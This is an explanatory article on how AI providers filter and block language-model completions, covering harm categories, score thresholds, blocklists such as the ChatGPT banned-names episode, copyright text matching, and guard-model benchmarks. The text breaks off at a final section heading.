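# Output filtering and blocked completions in generative language models

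## What it means to block a completion

Output filtering means checking the text a generative language model has produced and withholding some of it from the person who asked for it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI build such checks into the services they sell. The text they try to block includes hate speech, sexual content, graphic violence and instructions that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

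A *completion* is the text that a language model produces to continue or answer a *prompt*, the text it receives. OpenAI (2020) used the word when it opened its GPT-3 models to outside developers, who sent in text and received a continuation meant to match its pattern. Most people now use these models as chatbots, and a chatbot's answer is also a completion. A *blocked completion* is a completion, or the rest of one, that the system withholds from the person who asked for it. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and sets its filters.

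### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For a given prompt it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the lengthened text until the reply is complete. After "The capital of France is", for example, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over thousands of other tokens. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps. For a prompt *p* and a reply made up of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ:

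P(*t*₁ … *t*ₙ | *p*) = P(*t*₁ | *p*) × P(*t*₂ | *p*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *p*, *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)

No term in this product represents truth or harm, so the calculation distinguishes a vicious sentence from a kind one only by how probable each is. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, stress that a model has no built-in way to verify whether its output is correct or harmful. Because the model produces a reply one token at a time, the whole reply can be checked only after the last token, and any earlier check covers only a fragment.

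The probabilities come from training on collections of text, much of it from the open internet. These collections often run to hundreds of terabytes, and Ji and colleagues note that even the developers do not fully know what is in them. The text includes abuse and propaganda. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that has processed enough Romantic poetry to produce new poems in a similar style. A model that has processed enough posts from a racist forum can likewise produce new posts in that style.

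A model can produce dangerous instructions without having learned from dangerous texts. If it can write working software, it can also write malware, and what it has learned from ordinary chemistry textbooks can help a poisoner. Providers therefore train their models further. In the most common method, people rank sample replies, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the provider adjusts the language model to favour replies with high predicted rankings. This makes harmful text much less probable but not impossible.

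### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and how much of each it would take to fill a room. The answer to the first question is on the warning labels. The person asking the second might be planning an attack, writing a crime novel, or feeling dizzy after cleaning a small bathroom.

The provider can check the request before the model answers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that runs both the prompt and the completion through classifiers, which are models that score how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. If the classifiers flag the prompt, the developer's program gets an error message instead of a completion. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads,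 including files and web search results, so an attached document could stop the question about cleaners even if the question's own wording would not.

If the request passes, the model generates a reply, which might give the warning without the quantities, decline altogether, or supply a recipe. The output check comes next. When Microsoft's classifiers find forbidden content in a finished reply, the developer normally receives no text, only a code giving "content_filter" as the reason.

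Delivery is the last stage, and it often overlaps with the two before it. Many products use *streaming*, which shows the user a reply piece by piece while the model is still generating it, so a block can occur mid-sentence. If a user seems to be breaking OpenAI's rules, OpenAI may delay the reply while it runs additional checks, and the user sees none of the reply if it fails them. For agents, which are models that act through other software, Microsoft also offers checks on what the agent is about to send to a tool and on what the tool sends back.

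A reply can arrive without having passed a filter. If Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, the request still goes through, and the only sign is an error note in the technical data that accompanies the reply.

Separate filters are about as old as commercial models. OpenAI listed content filtration among its safeguards for GPT-3 in 2020 and offered developers a free content filter to use with it (OpenAI, 2021). Layered checks are now standard practice. The reasoning, set out in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), is that every safeguard has holes and a second one may catch what the first lets through.

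### What counts as an output filter

An output filter is a check, separate from the model's own choice of words, that inspects generated text and can stop or replace it.

The requirement of separateness rules out *refusal*, in which the model generates words declining the request because its training made them probable. A refusal is a completion like any other, and the user receives all of it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also uses "refusal" for a classifier halting a reply, although the developer's program gets a special signal only when the classifier does so. The two may look much the same to the user.

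An output filter can even flag a refusal. If the model answers the question about cleaners by saying that it will not help anyone fill a room with toxic gas, the refusal itself mentions toxic gas, and OpenAI warns developers that its classifiers may flag refusals for this reason. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents an output classifier, points out that a refusal and a harmful reply can have the same prompt but need opposite verdicts. An output filter therefore cannot rely on the prompt alone and has to judge the reply.

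An *input filter* works from the question alone. Before any reply exists, it must estimate whether the model would respond to the question about cleaners with a safety warning or a recipe. The provider need not generate a reply that nobody will see, and no fragment of one can reach the user. When an input filter stops a request, there is strictly no completion to withhold, though the user still gets no answer.

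A provider could also intervene earlier, before training, by trying to delete every text about toxic gases from the training data so that the model has little to draw on. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which filtering the data made harmful output less likely but also made the models consistently worse on standard tests. Bengio and colleagues find that removal looks more promising against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against offensive text. That seems plausible, since writing an insult takes far less knowledge than developing a weapon. Removal is also indiscriminate, because a model trained without the facts about toxic gas cannot warn the person in the bathroom about it.

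*Steering* influences the choice of words during generation. A developer might place an instruction ahead of the user's question, telling the model to discuss only the safe use of cleaning products. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends such instructions to constrain topic and tone. They make a recipe less likely, but if the model produces one anyway, they do not keep it from reaching the user.

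Finally, a filter must be able to act. OpenAI's moderation service will score a reply for a developer as the model generates it, but the model still generates normally and the developer decides what to do with the score. Microsoft lets customers choose between "annotate" and "annotate and block". Annotation alone only measures the output, and it becomes filtering once somebody attaches a consequence to the result.

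### Scores, thresholds and errors

The classifiers used for filtering are usually much smaller than the model they check. OpenAI's classifier gives content a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, where a higher score means greater confidence that the content belongs in that category. In the company's example, a still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The filter blocks the picture if its score is above a set *threshold*. A picture that scores 0.85 would be blocked at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

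A score of this kind measures the classifier's confidence, not the severity of the content, so a description of a mild scuffle can score high for violence. Microsoft instead grades severity as safe, low, medium or high, and the customer chooses the level at which blocking begins. The meaning of a score can also change over time, and OpenAI tells developers that they may need to recalibrate their rules when it upgrades its classifier.

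A filter can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a permissible output that the filter blocks, such as a warning never to mix two products and to leave the room if they have been mixed. A *false negative* is a forbidden output that it lets through, such as a reply giving the quantities and method for mixing them. With a given classifier, lowering the threshold can only reduce false negatives and add false positives, because the filter still blocks everything it blocked before, and more. To reduce both at once, the provider needs a better classifier.

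When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. The company expected many false positives but accepted them because it judged that a single serious misuse could be catastrophic (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Blocked questions went to a less capable model, an arrangement known as *fallback*. In August, a retrained classifier cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing.

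What counts as an error depends on the scope of the provider's rules. Anthropic calls a block a false positive only when the content is outside that scope, and it places much professional virology and toxicology inside the scope because the same work can serve medicine or weapons. A virologist's legitimate question may therefore be blocked without counting as a false positive, even though the virologist would consider the block a mistake. Figures for a filter's accuracy may leave out such cases.

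### Borderline cases

A reply that breaks off halfway is a blocked completion if a filter stopped it, because the system has withheld the rest. The reader has still received the first part, which may be the part that mattered. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* instructs developers to treat such a fragment as incomplete and discard it. A reply that stops because it has reached the developer's maximum length is not blocked. The reader may see no difference, but Microsoft's system records the reason as "content_filter" when a filter stopped the reply and "length" when it reached the limit.

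A silently weakened reply is harder to classify. At its release, Fable 5 had a safeguard that made its answers deliberately less useful when it detected requests about building advanced AI models, and did not tell the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic apologized and agreed to make the safeguard visible about a day later, after researchers and developers protested. If the system weakens the answer during generation, this is steering and nothing has been blocked, because the user receives every word the model produced. If the system first generates a full answer and then substitutes a poorer one, the full answer is a blocked completion. The classification therefore depends on events inside the provider's system that the user cannot observe. The definition also excludes silent weakening during generation, which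 many users would resent more than an open block, since a user who is openly blocked at least knows to look elsewhere.

A reply is not blocked if the model was never going to give it, perhaps because the provider removed the relevant material before training, or because later training made the words extremely unlikely. The user may be missing something valuable, but the system has withheld no text, because it never generated any. Counting such replies as blocked would make the term meaningless, since the software passes over thousands of possible tokens at every step of generation, and every answer would therefore have a practically endless number of blocked alternatives.

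## Which outputs are blocked and how the categories are defined

Each provider writes its own list of forbidden content. Together, the lists cover hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, dangerous technical knowledge and private information about people. The lists overlap, but a passage that falls into a category at one company can fall into none at another.

### The main categories

Microsoft's "hate and fairness" category covers text that "attacks or uses discriminatory language" about people because of attributes such as race, religion, disability, sexual orientation or body size. It also covers ordinary bullying. Google's *Safety and content filters* defines hate speech as "negative or harmful comments targeting identity and/or protected attributes" and puts threats and abuse against an individual in a separate harassment category. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's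 public document on how its models should behave, forbade hateful content aimed at protected groups, including "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes" (OpenAI, 2025). Taken literally, Google's wording is the widest. It would cover "This religion has treated women badly for centuries", which is a negative comment about a religion but does not obviously demean anyone.

The differences are larger for violence. Microsoft's category covers descriptions of weapons and language about "physical actions intended to hurt, injure, damage, or kill someone or something". A museum label for a medieval sword and most of the *Iliad* fit that wording. Google has no violence category. A threat would count as harassment, and bomb-making instructions as dangerous content, which Google defines as content that "promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services, and activities". A bloody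 battle scene seems to fit neither. OpenAI had separate rules for extreme gore, praise of violent extremists and practical help with violence, which makes sense because someone writing a horror story has a different purpose from someone recruiting extremists or building a bomb.

Microsoft also defines sexual content by subject. The category ranges from anatomy and romantic relationships to assault and the exploitation of children, so romantic and criminal material differ only in severity. OpenAI prohibited erotica but expected the model to answer plainly when asked what happens during intercourse.

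Microsoft's self-harm category covers language about injuring or killing oneself and includes eating disorders. A filter that examines only the model's reply may miss some self-harm violations. OpenAI gave the example of a user who writes that they have lost their job, cannot pay the rent, and want to know where to buy a rope. A reply that most hardware stores sell rope doesn't mention self-harm, but OpenAI counted it as a violation because it ignored what the rest of the message implied.

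OpenAI used the term "information hazards" for dangerous technical knowledge, meaning detailed, usable steps for causing serious harm or breaking the law. Much of this knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, and OpenAI tried to separate the two by level of detail. The model was allowed to describe methamphetamine and its dangers in general terms, but not to give quantities, temperatures or reaction times. It was also allowed to confirm that the Ebola virus is on the US government's list of the most tightly regulated pathogens, but not to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen from a small sample.

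A user's stated intent could also make a permitted answer forbidden. If a user asked for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, OpenAI wanted the model to use the school formula and answer about 4.19 cubic metres. If the user said they needed the figure to buy enough explosives, the model was to refuse, although the user could still get the answer by asking again without mentioning the explosives. OpenAI's reason was that helping someone who has announced a criminal purpose amounts to endorsing it, which would apply even if the refusal prevented no harm.

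Whether information counts as private depends on context. OpenAI allowed the model to give out the office telephone number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal one, and it banned sharing private details even when they were already available online. A model that collects addresses on request saves people the effort of searching for a stranger's address themselves.

Neither Google nor Microsoft lists a category for defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A filter cannot identify defamation from the wording alone, because a sentence such as "The dentist was convicted of fraud in 2019" is defamatory if it is false and a matter of public record if it is true. Microsoft offers a check that flags claims not supported by documents the customer supplies, but this helps only if the documents mention the dentist. In 2025 OpenAI classed damaging inaccuracies about a person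 as errors of execution, alongside wrong drug doses. On that view, the remedy is to make the model more accurate, and filtering would help little.

### Severity levels, thresholds and fixed filters

Microsoft's categories are so broad that its severity scale largely determines which outputs are blocked. Text graded "safe" receives a label but always passes, whatever blocking level the customer chooses. If a crime publisher blocks violence only at "high" but hate from "medium" upward, a murder scene graded medium for violence would reach the reader, but a racist joke graded medium for hate would not. Microsoft's optional checks for attempts to trick the model, and for copies of known text or code, have no severity scale and return only a yes or a no.

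Google gives a reply two scores in each category, one for the probability that it is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be, and sorts both into negligible, low, medium and high. Under the default method, the filter blocks a reply if either score reaches the customer's threshold. In one of Google's examples, a reply scores 0.95 (high) for probability and 0.43 (medium) for severity in the dangerous content category. Even the most lenient blocking setting would stop it, because one high score is enough. A customer therefore cannot use this setting to block only severe harms, since the filter also blocks minor harms that have a high probability score.

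A reply can score high enough to be blocked without fitting the category's definition, as another of Google's examples shows. The developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. At the strictest setting, the filter blocks the reply as harassment, with a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, both of which count as medium. Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual, but these remarks are aimed at the universe. A setting that blocks only high scores would have let the reply through.

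For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, these adjustable filters are off unless the customer turns them on. Customers cannot turn off two other filters, which block child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information.

A fixed block on child sexual abuse material is easy to justify because no legitimate product needs such material, whereas a newspaper may need to print a racist quotation and a clinic has to discuss genitals. A fixed block on personal information is harder to justify, since a company might reasonably want an assistant that looks up its own employees' telephone numbers. Google's code for a reply stopped on these grounds refers to *sensitive* personal information, which suggests a narrower filter than the general description does.

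### The tiers in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec gives the model instructions, so it applies more directly to refusals than to filters, and OpenAI treats blocking particular requests as a separate precaution. But it explains OpenAI's limits on content in far more detail than Google's or Microsoft's filter documentation explains theirs. The October 2025 version divided disallowed content into three tiers, according to what could justify producing it.

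| Tier | Main examples | Allowed for educational or historical purposes? | Allowed when reworking the user's own text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No, apart from non-graphic discussion | No |
| Restricted | Weapons instructions, private personal data | No | Yes, if the model adds nothing dangerous |
| Sensitive | Erotica, gore, hate, extremist propaganda | Yes, in a suitable context | Yes |

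Under these tiers, a historian could ask for a sample of propaganda but not for a method of producing a chemical weapon, however old, because the restricted tier had no exception for history. OpenAI presumably left one out because century-old methods can still produce working poisons.

A rule's tier did not determine who could lift it. Developers and users could not override the rule against hate, while OpenAI could vary the rule on erotica between products or groups of users. The rule against personal abuse was only a default, so the model was supposed to comply if a short, balding professor asked it to mock his height and hair.

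The last column of the table refers to what OpenAI called transformation. The model was allowed to translate, summarize, classify or correct text that the user had pasted in, even if the result would otherwise be restricted or sensitive. For example, it could turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and telephone numbers, but it could not look up the same numbers online. It was also not allowed to fill gaps in the text or correct faulty weapons instructions, and a user who gave only a link or a title had not supplied the text.

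OpenAI argued that reworking material the user already has adds little risk. This is persuasive for a telephone list but less so for a racist pamphlet, because a translation can reach people who could not have read the original, and the pamphlet may harm or persuade them. OpenAI also argued that ordinary translation software can do the same job, which is a stronger reply to this objection than its first argument.

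OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise judgment in situations their instructions do not address, so the new document starts from five values. One is minimizing harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences.

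Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He found no change in the "red lines", OpenAI's commitments that its models should never help with the gravest harms, such as child abuse and the creation of biological weapons. The bans at the core of the prohibited and restricted tiers therefore continue. The description of the rules that nobody can override now puts more emphasis on exposing private information and breaking the law. The three tiers may not all have survived, however, because hate and erotica were mostly outside the red lines, and a document that relies more on judgment could cover both without a fixed tier.

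### Why hate is hard to define

Hate speech laws differ from country to country, so a provider cannot take a single definition of hate from them. In Germany, inciting hatred against a national, racial or religious group is a crime, and publicly denying the Holocaust can be too. The US Constitution protects most speech of both kinds unless it threatens someone or incites imminent violence. OpenAI's 2025 rules required the model to follow local law. If the law forced the model to leave out something OpenAI would have allowed, the model had to tell the user what kind of information was missing and why. Otherwise, OpenAI used one definition of hate worldwide, and it was much stricter than American law, which usually permits insults and slurs.

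The choice of protected groups is also disputable, since the word "hate" does not specify which groups to include. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn that excludes white people, and the model should write it without the exclusion. In another, the user wants to exclude parents, and the model should comply. US federal housing law protects families with children, although an appeals court has held that it does not govern the choice of a roommate.

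Even when people agree on a list of blocked categories, they apply it differently. This affects classifiers, which learn each category from examples that human annotators have labelled. For example, one annotator may read the comment "They should learn the language if they want to live here" as an opinion about immigration policy, while another reads it as a familiar way of telling immigrants that they do not belong. If three out of five annotators call it hateful and the provider trains the classifier on the majority view, the classifier learns that the comment is hateful, and the label does not record that two annotators disagreed.

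Quotation causes a further problem. Philosophers distinguish *using* a word from *mentioning* it. The sentence "Rats carry disease" uses the word "rats", while "'Rats' has four letters" only mentions it. A dictionary entry for a slur mentions the slur without insulting anyone. Because the word is spelled the same either way, a filter has to judge from the surrounding text whether it is being used or mentioned.

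OpenAI's rule did not allow a reply to quote hateful language without criticizing it. In one of its examples, a user asks for a specimen of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, with an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved reply quotes a 1930s leaflet about Jews, labels it as antisemitic propaganda and explains that the language is dehumanizing. The rejected reply gives the same quotation, attributes it to historical materials and adds that the slogan was common at the time, but does not criticize it.

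### A villain, a slur, a leaflet and a reclaimed insult

None of the three definitions works well for a novelist who wants a convincing speech for a racist villain. The speech is neither plain use nor plain mention of hateful words, because the villain uses them but the author does not. OpenAI's exception covered depictions of hate "from an objective point of view" in critical or educational contexts. A villain's speech is not objective, although the novel around it may be critical. OpenAI's corresponding rule on erotica and gore did name artistic contexts. Microsoft's and Google's definitions have no exception for fiction, so the outcome depends on the score and the threshold. Such speeches are difficult for providers because anyone can request one, remove the references to the villain and post the rest as a pamphlet. A whole scene in which other characters answer the villain is harder to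 misuse in this way and easier to recognize as fiction.

OpenAI's allowance for transformation almost exactly fits the case of a translator who meets a slur in a foreign novel. The translator has supplied the text, and a softened version would be a mistranslation. The case is still open to some dispute because slurs rarely have exact equivalents, and a model that picks a harsher English word has arguably added hateful content. A separate filter may also block a translation that the model's own rules permit. Microsoft does not mention translation in its definition of hate, and its system checks both the pasted original and the translation.

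Under OpenAI's rule, a historian can get quotations from propaganda only with commentary. That suits a school textbook but is much less suitable for an archive, because a catalogue of 400 leaflets should record what each one says and leave the condemnation to the introduction. Readers of such a catalogue already know what they are looking at. OpenAI's caution is understandable, because a chatbot cannot assume this of its users and a propagandist would also ask for a bare list of slogans. If the historian pastes in the leaflets and asks for a catalogue, the request becomes a transformation and the commentary requirement no longer seems to apply.

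The hardest case is a member of a group reclaiming an insult, because the person is actually using the word, but not hatefully. Many gay people describe themselves as "queer", which was once mainly a term of abuse, and other groups have taken up harsher words among themselves. Whether such a word is an insult depends on who says it to whom. The text often does not show this, and a user's claim to belong to the group cannot be checked. OpenAI's definition could be read as banning or allowing reclaimed slurs, because it explicitly forbade slurs, but as a form of hateful content aimed at a group. Allowing them is the better reading, at least when users are writing in their own voice, as in a poem or a speech for a Pride march. It is less clear that a chatbot should address the user with the same word, since the chatbot does not belong to the group.

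### Stricter boundaries for users under 18

Whether a reply is allowed can depend on the user's age, because some content is acceptable for adults but not for children. OpenAI's 2025 rules let the company vary its restrictions on erotica and gore by age. At the time, it was exploring how to permit more of both in age-appropriate settings.

OpenAI made its rules stricter for younger users. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a related setting that makes the chatbot more cautious about graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. It makes sense to single out roleplay, because a fifteen-year-old studying the Battle of the Somme needs to know how the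 soldiers died but does not need a chatbot to act out a death.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, has a separate section on safe completions for users under 18. A safe completion gives as much help as the rules allow, and the rules allow less for these users. OpenAI reports that Astra applies age-appropriate boundaries more consistently than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Consistency helps because a teenager can easily rephrase a request until an inconsistent model complies, but it doesn't show that the boundaries are in the right place.

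Age-based rules depend on the system having the user's correct age. If it mistakes a 30-year-old woman for a 16-year-old and withholds a violent scene from her novel, the filter may have applied the rules for teenagers correctly, but it has still blocked text she was entitled to read.

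## Word lists, text matching and classifiers

Once a provider has decided what to forbid, it needs a way to tell whether a reply breaks the rule. The cheapest method is to search the reply for listed words. A provider can also compare the reply with existing works, score its resemblance to examples labelled by people, or have a second language model read and apply the rule. Methods that take more account of meaning generally cost more to run, so providers tend to combine several methods.

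### Blocklists

A *blocklist* is a fixed list of words, names or phrases whose appearance triggers a block. The software usually converts the text to a standard form, such as all lower case, and then searches it for each entry. This requires no training and almost no computing power.

Microsoft's customers can apply a blocklist to prompts or completions. Each list can hold up to 10,000 entries, and each entry can be either an exact string or a *regular expression*, a pattern that can match several strings. The pattern "colou?r", for example, matches both "colour" and "color". A new entry takes effect after about five minutes. If a completion then matches the entry, it stops at that point.

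Suppose a bank is secretly planning to buy a competitor under the code name "Project Kestrel-9", and its staff use a chatbot that can search internal files. If the bank adds the code name to a blocklist, the filter will stop any reply that contains it, which is right because the bank wants to keep the phrase itself from spreading. Microsoft recommends blocklists for terms specific to one customer and considers its classifiers sufficient for most other purposes.

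Blocklists work much less well for obscenity. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Such mistakes are now called the *Scunthorpe problem*. Some filters replace the offending letters instead of blocking the text, and those that changed "ass" to "butt" turned "classic" into "clbuttic".

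Matching only whole words prevents both errors, but it does not help when innocent text uses a listed word in another sense. In 2006, a man in Manchester discovered that a filter had blocked his emails to the council about a planning application because he had called a structure an "erection".

Blocklists also miss unanticipated spellings. In 2004, Hotmail rejected the surname of a Scottish man called Craig Cockburn and first advised him to replace the "o" with a zero. The same substitution could have got a real obscenity past the filter.

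### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot broke down whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. It showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response", and the chat ended. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* listed three more: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

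One test that 404 Media describes suggests that an output filter was involved. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also produced the error. An input filter for "David Mayer" would not have matched that request, so the model probably generated the name and an output filter then stopped the reply.

Several of these people had complained about ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023, and according to Techdirt his name was already causing the error about a month later. Turley (2024) recounts in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that the chatbot invented a sexual harassment claim against him, set on a trip to Alaska that never took place, and cited a nonexistent *Washington Post* article. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted. Zittrain had made no such complaint, but the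 Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute he directs, posted a screenshot of ChatGPT failing to say who he was.

Techdirt concluded that OpenAI had hard-coded the names to avoid legal threats. This fits the behaviour and most of the names, but OpenAI did not confirm it. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, reported that "David Mayer" was working again by 3 December while the other five names remained blocked. Neowin's *OpenAI finally reveals why ChatGPT won't say "David Mayer"* reported that OpenAI attributed the Mayer block to an internal tool that had flagged the name by mistake. That explanation is compatible with a blocklist, since the mistake may have been adding Mayer to it.

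Blocking a name is a quick and very crude way to deal with defamation. Blocking Turley's name prevents ChatGPT from repeating the false accusation, but also from writing the true sentence "Jonathan Turley teaches law at George Washington University". Turley complained that OpenAI had removed him instead of the error. The block on "David Mayer" affected everyone with that name, including a theatre historian and an heir to the Rothschild fortune.

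### Matching against existing works

A blocklist contains entries that somebody has chosen, but to stop a model from reproducing songs, articles or computer programs, a provider has to compare the model's output with an enormous collection of existing text. Google treats this as a separate check. Its cloud service uses the code "BLOCKLIST" for a reply that stopped because it contained forbidden terms and "RECITATION" for one that stopped because of a possible copyright violation.

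Comparing every reply with every work in full would take far too long. A standard solution is to divide the works in advance into short overlapping stretches, such as every run of twelve words, and convert each stretch into a number called a *hash*. The software stores these numbers in an index, then converts each new reply in the same way and looks up the results. Identical stretches produce identical numbers, so a series of consecutive matches indicates a copied passage.

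GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, runs such a check on Copilot, its coding assistant. It compares each suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of all the public projects on the site. The lookup must take no more than 10 to 20 milliseconds because programmers see suggestions as they type. Customers can either block matching suggestions or receive them with a link to the original and its licence, which matters because some licences require anyone who distributes a program containing the code to publish the whole program on the same terms. According to GitHub, fewer than 1% of suggestions match public code.

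Copilot's coding agent, which works on tasks in the background, ignores the "Block" setting and only highlights matching code in its log, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). A company that has chosen to block copied code therefore still has to check the agent's logs for matches.

If Copilot suggested a long routine from someone else's library, comments included, the check would be right to flag it. GitHub tells users to test the feature by starting a function for FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise in which the program counts upwards, replacing multiples of three with "Fizz" and multiples of five with "Buzz". Copilot's suggestion will typically match public code because many people have written nearly the same few lines, so this match is much less useful. In "Block" mode, a student could lose an ordinary solution that belongs to nobody in particular.

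For other kinds of text, the provider has to decide how much copying is too much. Microsoft sets the limit at 11 words for song lyrics and 200 characters for news articles. It allows copying of a recipe's ingredient list and basic instructions, but counts a match of 40 or more characters from an anecdote about the dish as a violation. These limits are easy to apply, but a critic who quotes a whole verse of a song to discuss it will exceed the lyrics limit. Microsoft's index of code ends on 6 April 2023, so the check cannot detect copying from newer code. GitHub refreshes its index every few months.

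Text matching can detect shared words but not whether the user has a right to them. In *finishReason*, a developer named Daniel described a legal assistant he had built on Google's Gemini to summarize contracts and leases uploaded by his users. Its replies kept stopping midway because they supposedly resembled copyrighted works. The cause may be that leases consist largely of standard clauses that appear in thousands of other leases. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a website owner named Halas could not get Gemini to translate his own pages, and Google listed those same pages as the sources of the suspected copying. Someone replied that there was no way around the block and suggested making the model's choice of words more random, which might avoid a match but is a poor way to get an accurate translation.

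### Trained classifiers

The sentence "I know which bus your daughter takes home" is a threat when sent anonymously, but it contains no word that anyone would put on a blocklist and does not copy a known work. Detecting it requires a classifier that has learned from examples.

Developers traditionally train such a classifier on thousands of texts that people have labelled as safe or unsafe under a written policy. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the classifier never receives the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

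In a common design, the classifier converts the text into a list of numbers, *h*, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results with a constant, *b*. It then converts the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1:

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Each category has its own weights and score. During training, every text labelled unsafe adds a penalty of −ln(score), and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the penalties. An unsafe text that scores 0.9 adds 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights.

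Perspective, an early toxicity scorer that Google and its sister company Jigsaw released in 2017, helped newspapers moderate comments by estimating how likely readers were to find each one toxic. It relied heavily on individual words, and a slight misspelling could sharply lower an obvious insult's score. It was also designed for human comments, whereas a chatbot's reply often makes sense only together with the question.

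Providers now commonly use *guard models*, which are language models retrained to classify text. They can take much more context into account. Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023 and the fourth version in 2025. These models process the user's message together with the reply, then label the reply safe or unsafe and name the category. Qwen3Guard, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, adds a middle grade, "controversial", which the system counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

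A guard model should recognize the sentence about the bus as a threat if the user has asked for a message to frighten a neighbour. It might also flag the same sentence in a friendly note that continues "so I can meet her at the stop if you're running late", depending on how many similar harmless sentences its training examples included.

### How well guard models perform

Researchers usually compare guard models by their F1 score, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful texts that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is close to the lower one when they differ widely. If TP is the number of harmful texts that the model flags, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives, then:

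F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a test contains 1,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. A model flags 110 of them, 80 correctly and 30 wrongly, and misses the other 20 harmful replies. Its precision is 73%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 76%. A model that flagged nothing would classify 90% of the replies correctly, but its F1 would be zero. F1 does not count harmless replies that the model correctly leaves unflagged, and it depends on how much of the test is harmful. A score from a test with many harmful replies therefore cannot predict how the model will do on ordinary traffic, where such replies are much rarer.

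*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models on six collections of replies. The table gives the lowest and highest strict-mode Qwen3Guard scores, from SafeRLHF and XSTest, and the average over all six. The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model | Judges | SafeRLHF | XSTest | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | The finished reply | 70.5 | 92.1 | 83.6 |
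| Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B | The finished reply | 69.8 | 92.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | The reply as it appears | 64.6 | 87.5 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | The reply as it appears | 62.8 | 84.8 | 78.8 |

The 8B model scores about three points higher when it checks the reply after it is finished. Model size makes little difference. The 4B model does as well as the 8B model, and the smallest is less than two points behind the 8B model of the same type. This helps providers because a filter has to run on every reply, and smaller models need less computing power.

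The gap between tests is much larger, at more than 20 points for the same model. Part of the reason is that the people who made the tests had different ideas of what is harmful. Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, for example, has a strict mode and a loose mode, which differ only in how they treat controversial text. It scores higher in strict mode on a collection of prompts called Aegis (85.7, against 75.5 in loose mode), but higher in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation set (80.3, against 74.0 in strict mode). Kavumba and colleagues think that a mismatch between policies probably explains such results. An F1 score thus measures agreement with the test's policy as well as skill at recognizing harm, and a provider with different rules may get quite different results.

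The XSTest collection also includes harmless replies that share many words with harmful requests, the way an explanation of how to kill a frozen computer program would. Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B wrongly flagged 4.6% of the harmless replies in strict mode, and the 0.6B version flagged 7.1%. Guard models have therefore reduced the Scunthorpe problem but not eliminated it.

### Models that read a written policy

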